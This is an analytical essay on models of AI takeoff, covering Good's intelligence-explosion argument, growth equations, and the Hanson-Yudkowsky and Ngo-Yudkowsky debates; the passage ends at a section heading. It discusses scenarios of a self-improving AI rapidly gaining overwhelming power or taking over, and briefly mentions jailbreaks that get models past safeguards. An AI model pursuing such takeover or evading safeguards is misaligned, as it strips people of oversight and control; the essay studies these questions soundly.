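# Abstract and detailed models of AI takeoff

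## What takeoff models keep and what they leave out

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being roughly as useful as humans in research to being far more useful. A takeoff model estimates how fast that happens. Some models are a single equation, while others simulate AI companies, chip factories and whole economies, or describe the coming years month by month.

Nearly all takeoff models centre on recursive self-improvement, which means AI contributing to the research that produces more capable AI. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where it covers laboratories in which people still do almost all of the work, laboratories in which they do none, and gains that fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun on a small scale, since researchers have used AI to find a more efficient method of multiplying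 matrices and to help write the code of new AI systems.

The speed of takeoff matters because people need time to notice problems and fix them. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, tricks that get a language model past its safeguards. Today developers can patch a jailbreak once someone finds it. Faster feedback loops would leave less time for such repairs.

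Researchers disagree about whether we can learn much about this period from a general model. Some think that self-reinforcing growth follows recognisable patterns wherever it occurs, and that these patterns can guide judgement before anyone knows how future AI systems will work. Others reply that a general model leaves out the concrete steps by which one improvement in AI leads to the next, and that the answer depends on those steps. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes a related complaint in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the case for self-improving AI quickly becoming vastly more intelligent than people rests on "undersupported growth assumptions".

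Supporters of general models can cite precedents from physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* points out that a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit obey the same equation, although their parts have nothing in common. Someone who understood pendulums could therefore predict a good deal about the circuit. But physicists can check that the circuit obeys the equation, whereas nobody can check in advance that a takeoff will follow a given model, and much of the disagreement is about what could substitute for that check.

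### Good's argument

The best-known general argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

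Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills in the step that makes the process repeat. Suppose people designed the first such machine. A better designer than any human can design something better than the best machine humans can design, and so something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. If every machine does what it is capable of doing, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows. Chalmers then restates the argument as premises:

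1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. If there is such AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human ("AI+").
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse ("AI++").

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

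Laying the argument out like this forces an opponent to say which premise is false. But Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give a talk on it, complained on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers never defined his terms and gave no reasons for his premises. The published paper defines its terms and gives reasons for its premises, though its definitions depend, as Chalmers acknowledges, on the simplifying assumption that a single measure of intelligence applies to every system.

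Chalmers's argument is very general, but its second premise also depends on how people will build AI, which the argument doesn't describe. He supports the premise by claiming that the first human-level AI will come from an extendible method, and that extending the method will yield AI+, as the wiki entry *extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence* sets out. Whether this is true depends on the method. Developers who train a neural network can try a larger network or more data. Developers who copy a human brain in fine detail have no such obvious next step, because a more exact copy would only be closer to the human original.

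Good also discussed mechanism. About forty pages of his paper deal with meaning, memory and how groups of neurons might work together, and he expected this theory to explain part of the first ultraintelligent machine's behaviour. He did not try to explain the later machines. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all of them, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

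The argument also doesn't give a date or estimate takeoff speed. Good (1962) guessed that ultraintelligent machines would arrive in 1978, and by 1965 he was predicting one by 2000. Chalmers lists other forecasts, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's early prediction of a singularity by 2021, which Yudkowsky later disowned. Yudkowsky based his date on trends in computer hardware, while Ray Kurzweil based his forecast of human-level AI by 2030 on an estimate of when scientists could emulate a brain. The years 1978, 2000 and 2021 have passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against the guesses and trends behind those dates more than against Good's reasoning.

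### Omissions and convenient falsehoods

Any model that estimates takeoff speed has to simplify, and philosophers of science distinguish two ways to do so. Abstraction means leaving something out, as when a model of the solar system tracks the planets' positions but not their colour or chemistry. Idealisation means assuming something false for convenience, as when a physicist treats an ice rink as frictionless.

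Takeoff models use both abstraction and idealisation. Ord describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which "capability" means computational efficiency, roughly how much research labour a given amount of computing power can supply. This is an abstraction, because the model leaves out whether each new AI is also more intelligent than the last. Ord therefore calls it a model of a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. When Ord simplifies the model further by holding computing power constant, he is idealising, because companies keep buying chips. The justification is that efficiency might grow so much faster than the stock of chips that the error would be small.

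Some philosophers define abstraction so that an abstract description is incomplete but never false. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, count a description as an abstraction even if it neglects a factor that affects the outcome. Takeoff models often neglect such factors. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an analysis by the research group Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, gives probabilities that progress will accelerate. These probabilities leave out human bottlenecks such as regulation and conflict, and Forethought warns that the all-things-considered probabilities are lower. The omission does little harm as long as anyone who cites the probabilities includes this warning.

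Idealisations carry a different risk, because a system close to the ideal may not behave like the ideal one. Modellers can often remove a false assumption gradually, for instance by adding a little friction to the ice, and the prediction shifts only a little. But the simplest takeoff equations assume no delay between building a better AI and benefiting from its research. Ord finds that a fixed delay, however short, rules out infinite growth by a finite date, so a small correction changes the kind of growth the model produces.

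### Four meanings of "more detail"

The natural request for a more detailed model is ambiguous because "detail" can mean at least four things. Forethought's analysis contains some of each.

A more detailed model can have more variables. Forethought divides the single loop of Good's argument into three. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

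Detail can also mean estimating parameters from data instead of choosing them for illustration. Forethought cites an estimate that each doubling of the cognitive work put into AI software yields 1.2 doublings of output. Anything above 1 implies acceleration, but the range around that estimate runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so it does not settle whether progress would accelerate.

Physical processes also cause delays. Training a leading AI model takes about three months. Bringing new technology into chip factories and printing a stock of new chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Because of these delays, Forethought expects the software loop to allow the most sudden change.

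Finally, detail can mean a specified sequence of events. In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, software improvements drive a rapid burst of progress that slows after roughly a thousandfold gain. Better and more plentiful chips later drive slower growth.

A model can be detailed in some respects and sparse in others. Forethought's model has three loops and realistic delays, but Forethought calls its probabilities of acceleration (about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production) "very rough". The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 argument, which Chalmers calls the "speed explosion", is much less detailed but gives an explicit timetable. It assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once AI systems do the research and run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the whole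 infinite series takes four years. Chalmers notes that the argument requires the machines only to think faster, not to become more intelligent.

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) goes almost as far in the other direction. Sotala starts from research on human expertise and uses no growth equation. The research suggests that experts recognise patterns and run mental simulations, and he asks how far an AI could improve on each skill. He cites a forecasting tournament in which the best participants were as accurate about events 300 days away as the rest were about events 100 days away. They probably did this without considering vastly more factors, so a modest improvement in mental simulation might bring a large gain in foresight. Sotala concludes that AI could substantially exceed human abilities. He finds no practical minimum time for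 getting there, and he considers takeover within days or weeks plausible. His closer look at how thinking works did not narrow the estimate of how fast AI would improve, so critics who ask for the mechanism need to specify which one they mean.

### The growth equation

The simplest way to put a clock on Good's argument is an equation that links the speed of improvement to the level already reached:

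rate of improvement = k × capability^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly more capable AI speeds up further improvement, and economists have ways of deriving it from the productivity of research. Ord, who writes the exponent as r, describes three regimes:

- **p below 1.** Growth is slower than exponential. Each doubling of capability takes longer than the one before. At p = 0 capability rises in a straight line.
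- **p equal to 1.** Growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. A population of animals grows this way when births and deaths are both proportional to its size.
- **p above 1.** Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth.

Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation could fit well for a while, perhaps across an enormous range of capability, until growth nears some limit. Similarly, exponential growth models many populations well until crowding slows their growth.

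The value of p also depends on how capability is measured. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players, which gives p = 0. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, which gives p = 1. Modellers also choose the functional form, meaning the type of equation. Ord remarks that when they conclude that growth is either exponential or slower, or else heads for infinity, the conclusion comes mostly from the form they assumed.

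The table shows how long capability takes to reach various levels for three values of p. The numbers are made up to illustrate how much p matters and are not a forecast. Capability starts at 1 and k is 0.693, so capability would double in a year if it kept growing at its initial percentage rate.

| Growth exponent | First doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | Twenty doublings (about 1 million times) | Date of infinity |
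|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 1.04 years | 14.4 years | 43.3 years | none |
| p = 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | none |
| p = 1.1 | 0.97 years | 7.2 years | 10.8 years | 14.4 years |

The curves are very different mathematically, since only the one with p = 1.1 ever reaches infinity. Yet the slowest curve takes just twice as long as the fastest to complete the first thousandfold gain. After three years, capability on the three curves is 6.6, 8 and 10.3, a spread that could easily be missed with rough measurements. The gap widens later, with the slowest curve taking four times as long as the fastest to reach twenty doublings and eight times as long to reach thirty.

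Which parameter matters most therefore depends on the question. Capability rises a thousandfold within fifteen years on all three curves, so whether p is 0.9 or 1.1 makes no difference to that forecast. But whether growth keeps accelerating depends entirely on whether p is above 1. The constant k does not affect whether growth accelerates, but it does affect how long each gain takes. If the initial growth rate were enough to double capability in a month instead of a year, every time in the table would be twelve times shorter, and the first thousandfold gain would take between about 7 and 14 months. A government preparing for that gain would learn more from a good estimate of k than from settling the argument about p.

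## Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008: which abstractions can be trusted

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff in a long series of blog posts, which make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost without precedent. They disagreed most about whether a single AI could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

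Yudkowsky called this sudden rise "FOOM", by which he meant a rise taking weeks or hours. Hanson also expected very fast growth, but spread through the whole economy. As they argued, they found that they also disagreed about method, particularly about which general concepts to trust when reasoning about an event that has never happened.

### Two accounts of history

Hanson started from economic growth. In his account, the growth rate stays steady for long periods until something new abruptly raises it. He counted perhaps four such jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Their timing suggested to him that another was perhaps already overdue. The next jump would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double in a week to a month.

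This abstraction keeps total capability, which Hanson measured by population and resource use, and leaves out the particular inventions behind each jump. The forecast therefore did not depend on the next jump being AI. Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky started from optimisation, which he described as the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Jumbling the parts of a car at random will almost never produce something that drives, so whatever process makes cars must be searching very effectively. Natural selection and human thought are both optimisation processes in this sense.

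Yudkowsky then distinguished the process that does the optimising from the things it produces. Natural selection produces cats, which do not change how natural selection works. Human brains produce science, which improves how people think, but nobody has redesigned the brain itself. A few inventions did change the underlying process. Sex, for example, gave natural selection a new way to combine genes. An AI that understood its own design could rewrite its entire optimising process. He concluded that growth before such an AI would be a poor guide to growth after it.

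Hanson tried to test this account against the past. He reasoned that if changes to the optimising process matter most, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with them. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record and found that perhaps two involved such changes. Farming and industry also fitted the account badly. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers.

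Yudkowsky replied that growth is a poor measure of optimisation. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy will replace the old kind, yet the total number of wolves may fall. The biology is sound, but by making this reply he also gave up the evidence that could have supported his theory. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change in the optimising process to cause a speed-up if past changes had no clear connection with past speed-ups.

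### Hammers and hemlock

Yudkowsky had described Hanson's comparisons as surface analogies. Hanson answered with the example of a hammer. How hard it hits depends on its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil, while whether it would look good on a wall depends on its colour and texture. Comparing a hammer with a mask by colour and texture is therefore superficial for judging how hard it is to carry, but appropriate for decorating a room. Hanson argued that no feature is deep or superficial in itself, and that the features growth economists study are the right ones for understanding a sudden speed-up in growth.

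In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky (2008) responded with two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to observe that Socrates is human and that other humans have died from drinking hemlock. The other is to study his biochemistry and work out that a chemical in hemlock will stop his nerves from controlling his muscles. The second method can work even if nobody has ever seen a person drink hemlock, because it depends on how molecules behave.

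Yudkowsky wanted to know whether each abstraction grouped things because they looked alike or because the same causes were at work. He thought that using one word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly assumed Hanson's conclusion. Even the hammer example required some causal reasoning. Hanson had said that a hammer's volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry, but a thin ten-foot pin has little volume and is still a nuisance in a toolkit. People notice this when they picture trying to fit it in.

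One reader found the hemlock comparison unfair, since the first prediction sounds like a five-year-old's and the second like a graduate's, and asked how much anyone knows about the underlying mechanics of the thing in question. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky. Biochemists can make the second prediction because they have studied many molecules, but in 2008 nobody had studied a self-improving AI. Hanson replied that his abstractions came from the literature on economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

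### Testing near and applying far

Hanson turned this reply into a general rule in a post called *Test Near, Apply Far*. He argued that new theories and concepts are easy to invent, so we should first test them on cases we know well, and trust them much on unfamiliar cases only if they pass. Companies sometimes asked him whether prediction markets could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the method should test it on questions with many similar forecasts over a short period.

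Yudkowsky asked whether anyone following this rule could have foreseen the arrival of human intelligence using only concepts tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers "may well not have had enough to do a decent job". This is only a partial concession, because the fact that well-tested concepts can fail to anticipate something new does not make untested concepts any more reliable.

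In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky argued that even a good fit with history can settle less than it seems to. His example was Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles roughly every eighteen months. The same record fits at least three descriptions:

- Computing power grows exponentially with time.
- It grows with investment in factories and research, which has risen even faster, so returns are diminishing.
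- It grows with the amount of thinking that researchers have done.

The first and third descriptions are hard to tell apart using past data because researchers have always thought at human speed. But if researchers ran on the new chips, progress would continue at the same pace under the first description and accelerate under the third.

He found a similar problem in a model from growth economics, in which people create ideas by combining existing ones, for instance three at a time. The model's conclusions depend on only one consequence of this, that there are more possible ideas than people to explore them. A good fit with the data therefore supports that consequence but provides almost no evidence about how ideas arise.

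Yudkowsky then asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have followed the same course if computers could already run human-equivalent researchers in 1970, and which well-tested abstraction gives the answer. Hanson pointed to his own paper on growth with machine intelligence, which used one of the simplest standard models. Yudkowsky objected that the paper did not allow for minds that think faster than people, and asked how many assumptions Hanson could add to a tested model before it became an untested one.

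Hanson defended treating labour as a single quantity that combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky replied that nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and that having a hundred times as many researchers is not equivalent to giving researchers a hundred times as long to work. Hanson allowed that a model could treat the speed of researchers separately. Growth economics had not settled this choice for him, but the choice could greatly change the forecast for AI that thinks much faster than people.

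### Flatline or FOOM

Yudkowsky also used some simple mathematics to explain what is special about a feedback loop. Someone who owns a bond and spends the interest receives money at a constant rate. Someone who reinvests the interest gets exponential growth. In general, Yudkowsky described adding a feedback loop as replacing

y = f(t)

with

dy/dt = f(y)

so that progress depends on what the process has already achieved, and no longer on the passage of time.

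He applied this to an imaginary world in which chip engineers run as software on their own chips. Let y be the total time the engineers have experienced, and let computing speed be e^y, so that it grows exponentially with the engineers' own time. Faster chips make the engineers experience more time per calendar year, which gives

dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant. This reaches infinity at time C. Written in terms of computing speed s, the equation becomes ds/dt = s², which is the growth equation with p = 2. This is the same pattern as Solomonoff's speed explosion, with a first doubling of eighteen months.

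Yudkowsky said that this scenario was not remotely realistic. He used it to show the difference between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them. Hanson had offered a real test case, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s developed the mouse and an early hypertext system as part of a plan to build tools that would help them build better tools. The team did not become radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought the team fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the feedback was too weak, because each improvement did not speed up the team enough to produce the next.

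Yudkowsky expected that in a real self-improving AI, either improvements would soon stop leading to further improvements or progress would explode. A gradual takeoff at a human pace would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

Hanson replied with the example of a start-up whose founders examine many models of demand for their product. In half of the models sales stay low, and in the other half they reach billions. This is a poor reason to expect billions, because very few companies grow that much. Similarly, the fact that we can construct models of explosive growth is weak evidence that it will happen.

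The growth equation also gives Hanson some support. In the table above, growth with p at 1.1 eventually explodes, but people would have years to see it coming. The keyhole is therefore wider than Yudkowsky suggested, at least when growth starts slowly and p is close to 1.

Yudkowsky himself did not believe that mathematics could predict the path of a hard takeoff. An AI might suddenly gain access to far more computing power, or get stuck on a difficult problem, and feedback would amplify the effects. "So I stick to qualitative predictions," he wrote. But his predictions did exclude some outcomes. He listed three things that should not happen:

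- An AI improves itself from a low level up to that of a very smart human and then stops.
- Programmers push an AI that does little self-modification up to human level and then somewhat beyond the smartest humans, and it keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings or setting off an explosion.
- Many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy undergoes a shared, exponential speed-up. This was his summary of Hanson's view, and he warned that he might have it wrong.

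He did allow that programmers might push an AI smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely, and said it would count against him to some degree.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put the question in economic terms. An AI can use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which give it more intelligence. He asked how large the returns on this kind of investment are. He pointed out that Hanson's earlier growth model did not include agents smarter than any human, and that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents building still smarter ones.

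Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows exponentially if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. (This k is unrelated to the constant in the growth equation.) In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because the growth depended on a small share of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. With the same k but no delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each round takes as well as how much each round adds.

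Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain in ability requires exponentially more computing power. Engineers might build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve only a little more than a single copy would. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.

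In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and each round is short. Yudkowsky argued that this was possible mainly because human evolution did not need exponentially more natural selection for each gain in intelligence. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

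Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed returns and state which assumptions the historical record rules out. This came closer to the testable theory Hanson had asked for, but Yudkowsky still didn't expect precise forecasts. Fermi could calculate when his reactor would start because he understood uranium and neutrons, and nobody understood thinking that well.

### How the predictions fared

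As of October 2026, neither man's main prediction has come true or clearly failed. No AI has taken itself from obscurity to dominance in a few weeks, and the world economy is not doubling every month. The debate also contains many smaller predictions, and readers who have since scored them disagree about several. Some of these predictions followed from growth economics or the theory of optimisation, while others were guesses about how engineers would build AI.

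Hanson's two clearest mistakes were guesses about engineering. He admired Cyc, a huge handwritten database of common-sense knowledge, and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing about the real world. Today's language models learn from ordinary text, without Cyc. Hanson also thought that "emulations", detailed copies of human brains running on computers, would probably arrive before AI that people had designed. Designed AI is now in everyday use, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Growth economics implied neither guess, so these mistakes are little evidence for or against it.

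Yudkowsky's clearest mistake concerned computing power. He suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a human's, though he called this "a very rough eyeball estimate". By 2011, Hanson was arguing that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. Later developments fit Hanson's view much better, since progress over the next decade and a half relied on enormous increases in computing power, and the leading developers of 2026 train their models in vast data centres.

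Yudkowsky's estimate failed as a forecast of how AI would develop, though better algorithms have certainly mattered and a more efficient way to build a mind may yet exist. Some readers defend him by pointing out that today's research papers might have been more useful to engineers in 2008 than today's chips, but that doesn't make the forecast right. The estimate also didn't follow from his theory, which lists computing resources and the efficiency of their use as separate factors but doesn't rank them. Hanson's view of hardware likewise came more from the experience of older AI researchers than from growth economics.

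Hanson's best prediction came from the economics of innovation. New technologies tend to start out in many incompatible designs and then converge on a few, after which improvements spread easily. Yudkowsky looked at the variety of AI designs in 2008 and expected improvements to stay inside the system that made them, unless conditions changed drastically. Conditions did change, and most leading models now use some version of the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Improvements to it can help with language, images and speech.

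Readers disagree more about whether AI systems can share what they have learned. Engineers can connect an image model to a language model, and can sometimes combine two models by averaging their numerical weights. But averaging generally works only if both models started from the same partly trained network. When models were trained separately, developers usually train one on the other's answers instead. So Hanson was right that methods would spread, but part of the barrier Yudkowsky described remains.

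Yudkowsky did better on generality. He argued that human skills depend on shared mental machinery, so an AI able to do biology research at a human level could also learn many other jobs. General-purpose models that write software, solve mathematics problems and answer medical questions fit this view better than a collection of narrow specialists would. Yudkowsky claimed GPT-3 as evidence for his side in later dialogues with other researchers. His expectation that progress would come from a few deep insights is harder to judge. The transformer is arguably one such insight, but each new model also depends on many small engineering improvements of the kind Hanson expected.

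They also disagreed about how much AI would need accumulated human knowledge. Hanson thought this knowledge was essential, whereas Yudkowsky gave more weight to the design of the mind. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise by playing against itself. Outside games, present evidence favours Hanson, because developers of general-purpose models still begin by training them on a large share of everything people have written, even though they now add a great deal of training by trial and error.

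Developers have pushed AI past average human performance on many tasks without a sudden explosion, which is close to a path that Yudkowsky considered possible but unlikely. He ruled out a smooth rise beyond the smartest humans, and it is less clear whether that has happened. The best models of 2026 outperform specialists on some problems, but people still direct the research that improves them. The models do a growing share of that research, so an explosion could still follow.

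### Hanson's ways to vet an abstraction

In a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson says that his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is a lack of vetting. He suggests several tests. One is to look for examples and check whether the abstract claims hold in them, as he had done with Engelbart. Another is to start with the examples, look for patterns and see which abstractions fit.

If an abstraction is supposed to have a symmetry, meaning that some change should make no difference, one can make the change and check. Converting the same capabilities to another scale, for example, should not change the date a takeoff model predicts. If one abstraction includes another, one can work through the same problem with both. Hanson's single quantity for labour includes both the number of researchers and their speed, so a modeller could compare forecasts from a model that uses it and one that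 keeps the two separate. If two related abstractions apply to the same thing, one can check whether their conclusions agree.

Hanson adds that these are only examples and that there is no general answer, since each academic field tests ideas in its own ways. A reader of *Vet Abstractions* objected that approval by respected scholars is not enough, because respected scholars in medicine before the twentieth century and in physics before the seventeenth were wrong about most things. The reader thought both fields improved when people began to check ideas against experiments and mathematical proofs.

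## Ngo, Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021: must a general theory make predictions?

In late 2021 Yudkowsky revisited the 2008 arguments in a series of written conversations with two other AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. Ngo and Yudkowsky held the first on 5 September. By then, neural networks trained on huge amounts of data could write fluent text and beat the best Go players, and none had gained these abilities by rewriting itself. The three researchers discussed topics from government policy to nanotechnology, but they kept returning to Hanson's question of how much to trust a general theory about minds that nobody has yet built.

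### From chimpanzees to humans

Much of Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff rests on one precedent, the evolution of human intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six or seven million years ago, and their brains have a similar design, though the human brain is about three times as large. This is a modest change in a short time by the standards of evolution, yet humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees have only simple tools. Yudkowsky infers that a modest improvement to a mind can make it enormously more capable, and that AI could make a similar jump.

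Ngo told Yudkowsky that he had found the human precedent fairly compelling until he looked into the specifics. Part of the human jump came from a sharp cultural shift, which he didn't think AI training would repeat. Once people could pass on what they had learned, knowledge built up over generations. A language model learns from that knowledge from the start of its training, so it doesn't suddenly gain access to it later.

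Yudkowsky replied that AI has advantages humans lacked, and repeated his point from 2013 that an AI, unlike a brain, can run on more computers. Ngo said the details had weakened this argument for him too, because in 2021 it was hard to improve a trained network's answers by giving it more computing power as it worked. Yudkowsky expected engineers to replace designs that had this limitation, plausibly before anyone built a general AI. He was right that the limitation would be overcome. Since 2024, leading models have used more computing time on harder problems and have become much better at mathematics and programming as a result. This confirms one of the advantages he named, but it doesn't show how large a jump to expect.

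Yudkowsky had also suggested that learning more about how intelligence works should shift people's views in a predictable direction. Ngo was a counterexample, since the specifics had moved him away from Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky had specific ideas about how to build a general AI, but he would not use them to answer. He thought that publishing them would be dangerous if they were true, and that an argument based on them would be unsound if they were false. This reason is coherent, but it means nobody else can check the mechanism he had in mind.

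Yudkowsky instead offered the more general lesson that complicated systems have thresholds as well as smooth trends. In his view, we imagine that a process is smooth throughout only when we don't know its details. Culture was a threshold in human history, and he expected AI to have strange thresholds of its own, though he could not say where.

Ngo answered that people will do whatever AI cannot. If an AI can do nine-tenths of a job and a person does the rest, the pair is already useful, so automating the last tenth makes less difference. He thought culture arrived so abruptly because early humans had no other intelligent species to learn it from. Yudkowsky agreed that businesses would combine human workers with whatever AI did well. But he expected them to settle for these easy profits, so AI would have little effect on world output until it could bypass the human economy altogether.

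Yudkowsky had become slightly more gradualist since 2013. DeepMind's Go programs took a couple of years to get from professional strength to far beyond it, and several papers suggested that natural selection had continued to change human minds over the last few thousand years. Both implied that the gap between ordinary and outstanding human ability, which AI would have to cross, was wider than he had assumed.

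### The right argument about the wrong subject

In another conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what Yudkowsky had got wrong in 2008. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had concentrated on one powerful abstraction, recursive self-improvement, and neglected how messy such abstractions become in the real world. Yudkowsky admitted a mistake but described it differently. He compared it to a start-up that worries about how to serve a million users, and may have a sound theory about that, but fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app.

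Similarly, he said, developers found they could make great progress with thousands of specialised chips, without any AI improving itself. His argument about self-improvement could still be correct for a later stage. He added that he had always meant it to explain how AI would go far beyond human level, and had not relied on it to explain how AI would reach human level.

Ngo replied that a forecast also needs the premise that nothing else will make the abstraction irrelevant. If that premise is false, an argument that is correct about the abstraction is still incorrect as a forecast. Yudkowsky accepted this and said that people should state such premises. This is a demanding requirement for anyone using a takeoff model, because even if the equation describes self-improvement correctly, the forecast can fail when another source of progress arrives first. In this case, leaving out the other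 source made progress look harder than it was, and Yudkowsky argued that the surprise counted against Hanson's reasons for expecting slow AI progress.

### The demand for advance predictions

The argument about predictions began with expected utility theory, which describes an agent that chooses by weighing the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Yudkowsky believes that any AI able to solve many new and difficult problems will by default work roughly like this. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. He said that people easily overestimate how strongly existing data support an elegant theory, and that falsifiable predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this.

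Yudkowsky first answered that the theory's predictions are too familiar to impress anyone. Evolutionary theory implies that people will enjoy sex. This is a real prediction, since creatures might have enjoyed rolling down hills instead, but most people dismiss it as common sense. Expected utility theory likewise implies that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. He also argued that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general problem-solving we can learn from. In his view, we can either reason carefully about what theories imply for those two, or claim to be too humble to do so and then rely on some other theory without admitting it.

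Yudkowsky gave a stronger answer in a later exchange of comments. He distinguished Newton's theory of gravity, a claim about the world that helped astronomers find Neptune, from calculus, a logical tool. He argued that it would have been odd to demand that Newton show something valuable calculus had produced before he applied it to the planets, and that the sensible question was whether the planets' motion fitted the mathematics. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was holding ideas like probability theory to a standard meant for theories like gravity. In his view, people can trust an abstraction of this kind in a particular case when each step linking it to that case is sound. A sympathetic reader added that someone who understands why energy is conserved can reject a perpetual-motion machine without testing it, and that critics should say which step of an argument fails.

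Ngo accepted the example of calculus because its application to mechanics is clearly defined. He doubted that expected utility theory applied as clearly outside a few artificial domains. Admitting that he exaggerated, he said that asking him how the theory was wrong about AI was like asking how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. Money flows and markets can be turbulent, but nobody has specified what pressure or viscosity would mean for a market, so there is nothing definite to refute. He used advance predictions to distinguish precise concepts from evocative metaphors.

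Another reader suggested an example of such a prediction. Bacteria can often turn one nutrient into another by several chemical routes. If they use their resources efficiently, it should be possible to assign each substance a value so that cells suppress any reaction that turns higher-value inputs into lower-value products. Biologists could look for exceptions. The theory would predict that any exception gives the cell some unnoticed benefit, and if biologists found no such benefit, that would be evidence against the theory.

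Ngo's objection is stronger against takeoff models than Yudkowsky acknowledges. Although the mathematics of feedback needs no experimental confirmation, an equation can't forecast anything until someone specifies which measurable quantity is growing and explains why the equation will still hold as AI improves. The same requirement applies to Yudkowsky's own example. He did adjust his confidence, saying that he would speak very differently if this were thermodynamics.

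He also made some predictions in passing, including that AI would kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. This prediction came from his view that AI would change the economy little beforehand, so its failure is almost no evidence against expected utility theory.

Ngo later concluded that different attitudes towards high-level abstractions had limited the whole exchange, as they had in 2008. He found these differences hard to define, let alone resolve. He suggested that people who disagreed with Yudkowsky try to understand his worldview well enough to derive its conclusions themselves, which might reveal more specific disagreements.

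### Christiano's gradual takeoff

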